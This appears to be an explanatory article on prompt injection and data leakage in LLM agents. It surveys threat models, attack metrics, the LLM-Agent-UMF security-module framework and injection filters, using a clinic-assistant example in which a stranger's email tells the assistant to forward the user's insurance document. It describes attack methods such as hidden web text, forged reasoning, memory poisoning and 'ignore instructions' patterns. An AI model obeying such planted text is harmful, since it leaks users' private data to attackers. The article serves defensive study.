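# Security modules in LLM-based agents: preventing data leakage and resisting prompt injection

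## Agents, prompt injection and data leakage

An LLM-based agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. The LLM, called the underlying model, only produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions. People now connect agents to their email, calendars and bank accounts, so the same program has access to private data and reads text written by strangers.

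In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Injection often causes data leakage, the disclosure of information to a recipient who should not have it, but leakage also happens without an attacker. Developers try to prevent both with a security module, the part of an agent that checks inputs, outputs and data transfers against a set of rules.

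In this example, an assistant has access to its user's mailbox, calendar and files. The user asks it to book an appointment at a clinic that takes bookings through an outside online service. The assistant needs a free slot in the calendar, the referral letter that a doctor sent by email, and a few personal details for the booking form. The same mailbox contains an email in which a stranger tells any assistant that reads it to forward the user's insurance document to an outside address.

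### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The clinic assistant would go through the same steps:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions for the model), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should carry. In Codex the order runs from system through developer and user down to assistant, the role of the model's own messages.
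2. The software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in response.
3. Those tokens form either a final message to the user or a tool call, for instance a request to search the mailbox for the clinic's name.
4. The software runs the tool call and appends the result to the prompt. Here the result is the text of several emails, the stranger's among them.
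5. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next output: a look at the calendar, say, or a submission to the booking service. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the history carries over into the user's next turn. An instruction that the assistant reads once therefore stays in the model's context at every later step, at least until Codex shortens the conversation, which it does once the token count passes a threshold. Bolin noted that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Many of these calls bring in outside text, and some can send data out.

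### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection exploits a related weakness in databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a field on a web page. If the program pastes that fragment into a query, the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends a query with an empty slot, and the database determines which parts are commands before the input fills the slot. The database therefore treats the input as a value, whatever it contains.

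The remedy for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar that a parser can apply. Natural language has no equivalent, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as ordinary sentences in one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a model only predicts the next token and has no categories of "data" and "instruction" to enforce. He doubted that prompt injection would ever have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection, and described the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using the program's privileges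 for them.

Role markers are special tokens that the software places around each message to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. They are not a complete defence against prompt injection, because they sit in the same stream as everything else and the model has learned what they mean only from training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers affect the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

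Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. With correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, so the style of the text outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment with forged reasoning planted in prompts supports a causal interpretation. When Ye and colleagues rephrased the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

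A different architecture might help. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of nine models, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced reliable separation in models that stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposed building the separation into the model by rotating the vectors that represent data tokens, so that a word has one internal form as data and another as an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training. Unlike a parser, however, ASIDE does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data, because the network has to learn what to do with the rotated vectors.

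### Injection, jailbreaking and oversharing

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. The early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the user typed text to override the developer's instructions or extract the hidden system prompt.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an application will retrieve it, without interacting with the application directly. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Web page text that was invisible to human visitors could steer the chat sidebar that read the page. The paper also described injections delivered by email, in images, and by users who copy text from an attacker's site into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues foresaw an assistant reading instructions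 in an email, gathering personal data and mailing it out, which is almost exactly what happens in the clinic case.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection use overlapping techniques but involve different parties. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defined a jailbreak as a user's attempt to defeat the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content, and a prompt injection as a third party acting against the user. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, likewise reserve the word "injection" for attacks by third parties. Direct injection fits neither definition neatly. Ye and colleagues count a user's message as an injection when it impersonates a higher-ranking role, which excludes a jailbreak that only presents a forbidden question as fiction. For the clinic assistant, the practical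 difference is that a jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, while the stranger's email harms someone who asked only for an appointment.

An agent can leak data without an attacker or any malicious text. Suppose an assistant booking a medical appointment pastes the entire referral letter, including the diagnosis, into the form's remarks box, although the service needed only a name, a date of birth and a time. A filter that looks for malicious text would find none. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) reported a comparable case, in which OpenAI disclosed that its own research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites.

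Agents also overshare inconsistently. In a response to a request for information on agent security, researchers at Princeton University noted that even an uncompromised agent can behave differently on identical inputs. They gave the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. Similarly, an assistant that withholds a user's diagnosis in one test may disclose it in the next, so a single clean run is weak evidence that it won't leak data.

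### The threat model

A threat model specifies what a defence protects and against whom. Narisetty and colleagues set out the version now standard in work on agents. In their model, the defence protects the integrity of consequential actions (tool calls, writes, payments) and the confidentiality of the data the agent can access. The system prompt and the user's own input are trusted, though users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. Everything else is untrusted: web pages, emails, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents.

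In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) similarly ranks the sources of instructions from the developer, through the operator (the business that deploys the agent) and the user, down to the environment. Chu says most agents invert this order in practice and treat text from the environment as authoritative.

The attacker in this threat model controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can revise the attack. The attacker cannot change the language model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Security research customarily assumes that the attacker knows the defences, because a test should show how well a defence works against someone who understands it. Assumptions about the attacker's access to the language model vary more. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect its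 weights and internal states, those who see its output together with probabilities, and those who see only its output.

The clinic attacker has the least access of all. They send an email, cannot see the mailbox, and learn that the attack worked only if the document arrives. If the assistant is a commercial product, however, they can buy the same one and test the attack on their own mailbox. The attack also does not have to work immediately. Chu describes planted text that an agent saves to long-term memory in one session and acts on weeks later.

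Some leaks fall outside this model. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* described an experiment in which researchers led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets. Data from at least three providers was exposed, and thieves tested some of the stolen keys within hours. Checking the recipients of an agent's emails would not prevent such leaks, because the prompt leaks on its way to or from the model. The researchers advised, among other things, filtering secrets out of prompts before sending them.

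### Measuring attacks and defences

Tests of prompt injection usually count the scenarios in which an attack succeeds. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data that directs it to perform a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task, as when a clinic's agent sends an insurance document to a stranger.

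The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario after *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate per scenario would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so 5% per attempt would become about 40% after ten attempts.

Because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in two of ten scenarios and never in the other eight. The average success rate per attempt is 10%. After ten attempts, attacks have succeeded in just under 20% of scenarios, and further attempts barely raise that figure. If every scenario had the same 10% chance per attempt, the figure after ten attempts would be 65%. Published results show the same flattening.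 For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates in coding environments of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The formula would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. On a different benchmark, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen for the newer Claude Opus 5.

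Confusing the share of attacks that succeed with the share of environments eventually compromised leads to large errors. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a web browser with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% is the share of all attacks that succeeded. It therefore cannot be compared with the 63.0%, which also comes from a different setting.

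Attack success rates also depend on what counts as success. CAISI averaged the rates for five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25, but these figures don't show which tasks the agent carried out. Kurakin and colleagues instead chose harmless, irrelevant tool calls as the attacker's goals, because a model that follows injected instructions may still refuse an obviously harmful act, which would make it look more resistant to injection than it is.

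A defence can also interfere with legitimate work. Suppose a filter screens 1,000 emails, ten of which carry planted instructions, and it catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is only about 2%, but 20 of the 29 flagged emails are harmless, and some may be ones the user needs, such as a doctor's referral letter. A broader measure is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence on. A filter that deleted every email would stop every attack by email, but the agent could not complete any task that depends on reading email. According to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with CaMeL, a system that enforces rules outside the model, against 84% without it.

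All these numbers depend on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, regardless of the defence under test. A benchmark of saved attack texts is cheap and repeatable, and it shows whether a defence stops known attacks. In an adaptive attack, a person or a program keeps revising the text in response to the defended system's behaviour until the attack works or the budget runs out. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, CAISI's strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for most of the twelve published defences they attacked.

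The result of a test with adaptive attacks holds only for the attacker and budget used. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became significantly less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

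## Where a security module sits in an agent

*LLM-Agent-UMF* (Ben Hassouna, Chaari and Belhaj, 2024; later accepted by *Information Fusion*) introduced the name core-agent for the software that runs an agent's loop, and proposed a standard design for it. Most agents already had this component, but earlier accounts of agents left it implicit.

The framework divides the core-agent into five modules. The planning module breaks a task into steps, the memory module stores and retrieves information about the task, the profile module sets the LLM's role, and the action module runs the tools. The security module monitors the action module and enforces rules on what the agent may do. The framework builds on an earlier survey, which included the other four modules but not the security module.

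Ben Hassouna and colleagues distinguish safety, which means preventing harm, from security, which means specifying what is permitted, by whom, when and how. A leak is usually a matter of permissions, as the clinic assistant shows. The user's insurance document is harmless in itself, and the user may well want the assistant to send it to the insurer. A filter for harmful content would not normally stop the assistant from sending it to a stranger, so preventing that takes a rule about who may receive it.

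### Three safeguards and two kinds of guardrail

The security module has three safeguards, each covering a different flow of text:

- **Prompt safeguarding** checks what goes into the LLM for injected instructions.
- **Response safeguarding** checks the text that the LLM generates. Ben Hassouna and colleagues added it because a survey of LLM defences had found that prompt checks may do little against advanced jailbreaks.
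- **Data privacy safeguarding** checks what the agent passes to external tools. Most earlier work on privacy in LLMs protected the training data, whereas this safeguard protects the data that an agent handles while it works. The framework assigns it techniques such as access control and encryption.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a clinic appointment. Prompt safeguarding examines the request, finds nothing wrong and passes it to the LLM. The LLM requests a mailbox search, which the core-agent runs, returning the doctor's letter and the stranger's email. The framework is unclear on whether prompt safeguarding also examines these emails. Next, the LLM fills in the booking form, and data privacy safeguarding checks the contents against what the booking service may receive. It should let the name, date of birth and time through and hold back the diagnosis. After the service confirms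 the booking, the LLM writes a message to the user, and response safeguarding examines it before the user reads it.

A guardrail is the mechanism that carries out such a check. With a rule-based guardrail, someone writes rules for what content to protect, and software compares each input or output with them and blocks any match or issues a warning. This suits insurance numbers, which have a fixed format. A diagnosis is harder to detect, because a doctor can describe the same illness in many ways without naming it.

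With an LLM-powered guardrail, the core-agent sends the text and the rules to an auxiliary LLM, which classifies the text, and the core-agent decides how to act on the result. Meta's Llama Guard is the framework's main example. Ben Hassouna and colleagues argue that such guardrails handle context better and need less manual upkeep than fixed rules. They acknowledge the extra computation and suggest small specialised models to reduce it. They do not mention that the auxiliary LLM also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to deceive it too. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) comes closer to this point by listing guardrails among an agent's dual-use components, along with the model, memory and tools.

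### Active and passive core-agents

Some core-agents don't have all three safeguards. Ben Hassouna and colleagues distinguish active core-agents, which manage the agent's work, from passive ones, which only carry out instructions. An active core-agent has all five modules and keeps a record of past steps. A passive one has only an action module and a security module, keeps no record, and leaves planning to the LLM. Toolformer, a method for training an LLM to write tool calls into its own text, needs only a passive core-agent. When the LLM writes a call to a calculator, the software runs the calculation and returns the result.

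| Part of the security module | Active core-agent | Passive core-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt safeguarding | Yes | No |
| Response safeguarding | Yes | No |
| Data privacy safeguarding | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| LLM-powered guardrails | Yes | Yes |

A passive core-agent keeps only the privacy safeguard because it exchanges data with outside services but does not handle the user's prompts or deliver the LLM's answers. In an agent with only passive core-agents, the LLM has to screen its own prompts. The framework's suggested method for this is adversarial training.

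A single agent can also combine several core-agents. Ben Hassouna and colleagues recommend one active core-agent with several passive ones. The active core-agent plans and sets the LLM's role, and the LLM uses the passive ones to reach its tools.

Passive and active core-agents can be hard to tell apart in practice. Gorilla, a system for calling software services, has a passive core-agent in one mode and an active one in another. The core-agent in GPT4Tools, which lets an LLM use image models, has no managerial role, but Ben Hassouna and colleagues classify it as active because it needs basic planning and memory for multi-step tasks. By that standard, the software around Codex would probably count as active too, since it keeps the conversation history. The classification matters for security because, under this framework, a developer who labels a core-agent passive does not have to check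 what enters the LLM.

### The survey of thirteen agents

Ben Hassouna and colleagues applied the framework to thirteen agents and recorded which modules each had. They reported that seven of the nine agents that use external tools (78%) lacked a security module. The two exceptions were ChatGPT and the chemistry agent ChemCrow.

The evidence for both exceptions is thin. ChemCrow's security module, which the survey describes as minimal, looks up safety information and stops the work if a procedure is dangerous. These checks protect chemists from accidents and have little to do with data leaks. Ben Hassouna and colleagues credited ChemCrow with privacy protection because it uses tools from IBM Research, and cited IBM's general privacy statement.

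They credited ChatGPT with a security module because it asks users for approval before it shares data with third parties. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's internal structure, so they had to guess at the rest. They asked ChatGPT 4o mini how to hot-wire a car, and it refused. They suggested that either the LLM had learned to refuse in training or separate software checked its input and output. A single refusal fits both explanations, and under the first there is no security module. For the larger ChatGPT 4o, they assumed separate software and concluded that it had all five modules.

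With only nine agents, reclassifying one changes the share lacking a security module by 11 percentage points. If ChemCrow were counted as lacking one, the share would be 89%.

The choice of agents is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Ben Hassouna and colleagues picked them to cover a range of functions, and the seven without a security module are research systems published in 2023 and 2024. Several, including Toolformer, are mainly methods for training an LLM to call tools, and researchers describing such methods had little reason to discuss privacy controls. The survey shows that early research on tool use neglected security, but it can't be used to estimate how many commercial agents lack a security module in 2026.

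Ben Hassouna and colleagues define a passive core-agent as having a security module, but none of the four passive core-agents in their survey had one. The definition describes how they think developers should build these agents.

### What the design leaves open

Ben Hassouna and colleagues evaluated the framework by designing five new agents from parts of existing ones. They say the exercise was meant to test the framework as a design guide, and they did not build or attack any of the agents. The evaluation therefore gives no attack success rate for any safeguard and no measure of how much legitimate work the safeguards would block.

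However, the exercise uncovered two leaks before anyone had written code. A design called LA1 combined the passive core-agents of Toolformer and Confucius, another tool-use system, and had nothing to monitor the data they sent to outside services. LA4, the most elaborate design, added an active core-agent and a security module taken from LLMSafeGuard, a system in which the LLM generates several candidate continuations and a validator rejects those that break a rule. LA4 had the same leak because the validator checks generated text, which is response safeguarding, and the passive core-agents' outgoing tool calls never reached it. An agent can thus have a security module and still lack the safeguard it most needs, which is another reason not to read much into a survey that counts modules.

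Ben Hassouna and colleagues found these leaks themselves. Three further objections are inferences from their definitions, and the paper does not discuss them.

The framework places internal tools inside what it calls the "privacy circle" and exempts communication with them from security measures. This is reasonable for a calculator but not for a mailbox, which contains text from strangers and can send data to anyone. A mailbox that belongs to the agent's own system would still count as an internal tool. If the assistant obeys the stranger's email, it sends the insurance document out through the mail tool, and the exemption covers that transfer.

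A mailbox is arguably an external tool, particularly if another company hosts it, in which case data privacy safeguarding would apply to outgoing mail. But this safeguard checks only what the agent discloses, so the stranger's email would still reach the LLM unexamined. Classifying each operation would be better than classifying each tool, because reading an email brings in untrusted text, sending one discloses data, and adding a private note to the calendar does neither. The framework allows such a rule, but developers would have to write it themselves.

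**Tool results may reach the LLM unchecked.** A passive core-agent has no prompt safeguarding and returns tool results to the LLM. In the recommended design, passive core-agents do much of the tool work, so they would deliver most of the untrusted text. The framework then relies on the LLM's own resistance, gained for instance from adversarial training. But Ben Hassouna and colleagues also write that adversarial attacks easily get around basic protections of this kind, which is why they add a separate security module to LA4.

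One passage in the framework describes prompt safeguarding as continuous filtering of the LLM's inputs. Tool results are inputs, so on that reading the active core-agent would screen everything the passive core-agents return. Another passage describes the active core-agent's security module as protecting communication between the LLM and the human, which would leave tool results out. Developers who use the framework should explicitly adopt the broader reading. An agent with no active core-agent, such as LA1, would need a prompt check in its passive core-agents, contrary to the framework's table of modules. The framework lets passive core-agents use both kinds of guardrails, so they have the guardrails needed for this check.

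**Some attacks contain no instruction.** In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can mislead an agent with false evidence alone. Suppose an email that appears to come from the clinic says that bookings have moved to a new website. The email does not tell the assistant to do anything, so a check for injected instructions would find nothing. The assistant might then submit the user's details to the attacker's site.

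An attacker can also plant records in long-term memory, the delayed attack that Chu described. In LLM-Agent-UMF, memory can sit inside the core-agent, while the safeguards apply to inputs and outputs, so they may not check a planted record again after it passes once.

The framework protects better against the false website than against the planted record. Data privacy safeguarding does not depend on the LLM's reason for sending data. If the new website is not on a list of approved recipients, the module can refuse the transfer even though the LLM has been misled into acting as if the clinic has moved. To protect against the planted record, the module would have to treat everything that enters the prompt as an input, including stored records.

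### One module or checks throughout the agent

All of these gaps arise where text or data takes a route that the security module does not cover. One alternative is to put security everywhere in the agent. *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also divides an agent into five modules, in this case planning, action, memory, interaction and security. It describes the security module as "integrated throughout" the agent's operations. The module monitors the agent's actions, interactions and decisions, and should adapt as new incidents become known.

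In principle, the account by Wang and colleagues covers the mailbox, the tool results and the memory, but it does not specify where each check takes place, what information it receives or what happens when it fails. A developer could claim to follow it without checking incoming email, and the claim would be hard to disprove. LLM-Agent-UMF is easier to criticise because it is more specific. Distributed designs can be specific too. AgentSandbox, proposed in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), assigns data minimization, traffic with outside services and the filtering of results to three separate components.

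The main practical advantage of a separate module is that developers can change it without touching the LLM. Ben Hassouna and colleagues stress this when arguing against relying on training alone. When a new kind of attack appears, the company running the clinic assistant can update a rule the same day, whereas retraining the LLM takes longer and may affect its other abilities. Developers can also reuse a module in another agent. In a design called LA3, Ben Hassouna and colleagues transferred LLMSafeGuard's validator to ToolLLM, an agent that had no security module. They reported no conflict between the parts, although this transfer was also only theoretical.

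A separate module also gives auditors one place to look. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) assigns access control, authentication and the logging of tool use to a security module, and extends its role to communication between agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar component, a "runtime core" that can keep credentials and session data away from the agent's other components and log every action. If the insurance document reached a stranger, an investigator could use such a log to find which email the assistant had read before sending the document. If the checks were spread across the mail tool, the browser and the memory, the investigator would have to piece the sequence together from several logs, assuming each component kept one.

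Putting the checks in one module also creates a single point of failure. A mistake in the module's rules, or text that gets past its classifier, affects every channel at once. Developers also have to choose whether a module crash stops the agent, which annoys users, or leaves it running unprotected.

Several checks in different places reduce this risk only if they miss different attacks. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both use the same auxiliary LLM on the same text, they will tend to miss the same attacks, and close to 10% could still get through. Running the same classifier in five modules would therefore add little protection. A check on incoming email and a fixed list of permitted recipients are a stronger pair, because wording that gets past the first has no effect on the second.

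The other weakness of a separate module is that it may lack information about the task. In LLM-Agent-UMF, the security module works independently of planning and memory. This separates it from the components an attacker is most likely to influence, but it also makes some decisions impossible. For example, the booking service may need the user's diagnosis for some appointments but not others. A general practice does not need it to reserve a time, while a specialist clinic may ask for the reason for referral. A module that receives only the completed form cannot distinguish these cases.

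This affects how to repair LA4. Ben Hassouna and colleagues propose either a security module in each passive core-agent or extra measures in the active core-agent's module, and leave the choice to future work. A check in the passive core-agent is hard to bypass because the data leaves from there, but a passive core-agent has no memory and little information about the rest of the agent. The active core-agent has the plan and the history, but it can protect only the transfers that developers route through it. The two solutions could be combined by having the passive core-agents hold each transfer until the active core-agent approves it, though this would add some delay.

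The module should not receive the agent's whole history. The history may include a stranger's email, and an LLM-powered guardrail that reads it is vulnerable to the same injection as the underlying model. The user's original request is a safer source, because the standard threat model treats it as trusted, but it may contain too little detail to settle what can be shared. A user who asks the agent to "book me an appointment at the clinic" has not said whether the diagnosis may go on the form.

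## Separate filters that check text before the model reads it

An agent can rely on its underlying model to check incoming text, or it can pass the text through a separate filter first. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes filter-based defences as screening the data an agent reads and dropping or flagging whatever they classify as an injection. For the clinic assistant, the filter has to block the stranger's email and let the doctor's letter through.

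### Fixed patterns

The simplest filter compares the text with a list of patterns. Developers usually write these as regular expressions, short formulas that describe strings of characters. For example, a pattern might match the word "ignore" close to the word "instructions". When a pattern matches, the agent's software blocks the whole text, strips out the matching passage, adds a warning for the model or asks the user what to do. Patterns can also find what a human reader would miss, such as the zero-width characters that attackers use to hide text in a document.

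*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in its own products. Developers can add their own regular expressions to respond quickly to a new attack. But an attacker can get past a pattern by rewording or translating the text. Patterns also match harmless messages, such as a colleague's email that says to ignore her earlier instructions about parking.

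### Matching against stored examples

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, compares meanings instead of characters. As Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, explained, it sits between the user and the LLM and works as follows:

1. The developer writes example messages and gives each a canonical form, a short phrase that states its meaning, such as "ask about opening hours". The developer also writes flows, which set out what should happen after a given canonical form.
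2. When a user's message arrives, the toolkit converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) names a small sentence-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as the one that does this.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the stored examples whose vectors are closest to the new one.
4. The toolkit shows these examples to an LLM, which writes a canonical form for the new message.
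5. If a flow exists for that canonical form, the software follows it, for instance by refusing to answer. If none exists, the LLM decides what to do next.

The output is therefore a label, and the developer's flow determines the response. A developer could store a range of attempts to override the system prompt under one canonical form and block them all with one flow. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the toolkit's effectiveness depends heavily on the nearest-neighbour search. An attack that resembles none of the stored examples may get a harmless label or none, leaving only the LLM's own defences against it.

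NeMo Guardrails also has an input check that asks an LLM whether the user's message is malicious. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this check and a similar one on the output blocked almost 99% of harmful prompts, up from 93% without them. They also blocked 2% of helpful prompts. The test used harmful requests typed by users, so it is weak evidence of how well the checks catch instructions hidden in documents. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit on its own in safety-critical applications.

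### Trained classifiers and guard models

A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, part of LlamaFirewall, is a small language model that scores text instead of writing it. Its two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, are small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The model gives each web page or email a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, LlamaFirewall drops the text before it reaches the agent's model.

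The first Prompt Guard also tried to detect goal hijacking, in which text diverts an agent to a different task. It raised too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. "Forward the insurance document to this address" is a normal request from the user but an attack in a stranger's email. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore limited Prompt Guard 2 to detecting explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its rules or imitating the markers of a system prompt. The filter could therefore miss a stranger's email that politely asks for the insurance document without using these techniques.

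PIGuard is a classifier of similar design, built to reduce false alarms. Li and Liu (2024) introduced it as *InjecGuard*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *PIGuard*. Existing classifiers had learned to treat certain words as proof of an attack. For example, one from ProtectAI flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

To correct this, Li and Liu first trained a classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

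NotInject is a set of 339 harmless texts that each contain one to three words typical of injections. The retraining cut false alarms on these texts from 36% to 13%. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43% of them, and the first Prompt Guard flagged 99%.

Llama Guard, Ben Hassouna and colleagues' main example of an LLM-powered guardrail, has a different purpose. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes it as a classifier that looks for unsafe content in a list of harm categories. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Llama Guard 3 had a false alarm rate of only 0.3% on NotInject in Li and Liu's test, but this is weak evidence of quality because a filter that misses most injections may simply flag very little.

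### Where the filter stands

A filter that checks only the user's message, like the input check in NeMo Guardrails, never receives the stranger's email, because the email arrives later in a tool result. To check the email, a filter has to run after the tool returns its result and before the software adds that result to the prompt. For this reason, Chennabasappa and colleagues scanned both user messages and tool messages in their tests of Prompt Guard 2.

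Files and stored memory also need filtering. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate guards for the user's query and the agent's plan, tool calls, memory and reply. The memory guard audits what the agent saves. Checking a record again when the agent retrieves it would also help, since developers may have updated the filter after the record was saved. The user's messages need checking too, because people paste in text from elsewhere.

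Long documents are harder to filter. Li and Liu limited PIGuard's input to 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, so the software has to split anything longer into passages. If a harmless report fills ten passages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 10% of such reports. Splitting also lets an attacker spread an instruction over two passages, neither of which looks suspicious alone.

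### Thresholds and rare attacks

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. How much this trade-off matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one document in 10,000 carries an injection, and a filter catches 95% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million documents, 100 carry an injection, and the filter catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, producing 9,999 false alarms, so under 1% of all alarms are real.

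For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents. Most test sets are too small to show whether a filter achieves this. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reported that no tested model with at least four billion parameters raised a false alarm on 125 harmless prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs up to 2.9%, which would mean about 29,000 false alarms in a million documents.

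The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does with flagged text. If it blocks everything the filter flags, the user in this example loses 9,999 harmless documents, possibly including the doctor's letter. If it asks the user each time, fewer than one question in a hundred concerns a real attack, and most people would probably start approving without reading. Removing only the suspicious passage preserves the rest of the document. Adding a warning preserves the whole document but leaves the decision to the model that the filter was supposed to protect. Hugging Face's *PIGuard onnx*, a page for a third-party copy of the PIGuard model, recommends blocking only at a score of 0.9 or more, because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text.

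Another option is to let a fast filter decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a slower, more capable model. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested this at eBay with GPT-5.5 as the second reviewer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the fast filters had to send GPT-5.5 over 91.8% of all texts, and the combined system still flagged more than 40% of harmless ones. This was partly because GPT-5.5's threshold favoured catching attacks so strongly that it had flagged 98.6% of harmless texts during calibration. The fast filters also made errors with high confidence. Before recalibration, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1.1% of being attacks. Errors like these reach the second reviewer only if the system escalates almost everything.

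### Measured detection and delay

Detection rates for Prompt Guard 2 vary widely from test to test. The table gives three of them, along with rates for other filters.

| Filter | Source and attacks tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Chennabasappa and colleagues: private set of English jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1% (fixed) | 92 ms |
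| Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin: indirect injections | 37.3% | 0.4% | not given |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Lan and colleagues: mixed, mostly indirect | 6.8% | 10.0% | 44 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | Lan and colleagues: same set | 82.9% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms |
| Llama Guard | Fomin: indirect injections | 27.4% | 3.0% | not given |
| PIGuard | Li and Liu: attacks from PINT and BIPIA | 77.4% | 14.3% | 15 ms |

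The type of attack explains much of the spread. Meta's private set consists of the jailbreaks that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. Lan and colleagues used 47,611 examples, and 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in outside content. Many such instructions may contain no jailbreak language. They warn that their mixture does not represent normal traffic. They used a default threshold of 0.5, but a stricter one that held false alarms to 1% didn't help. At that setting, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.2% of attacks, and the best of the four systems caught 12.5%.

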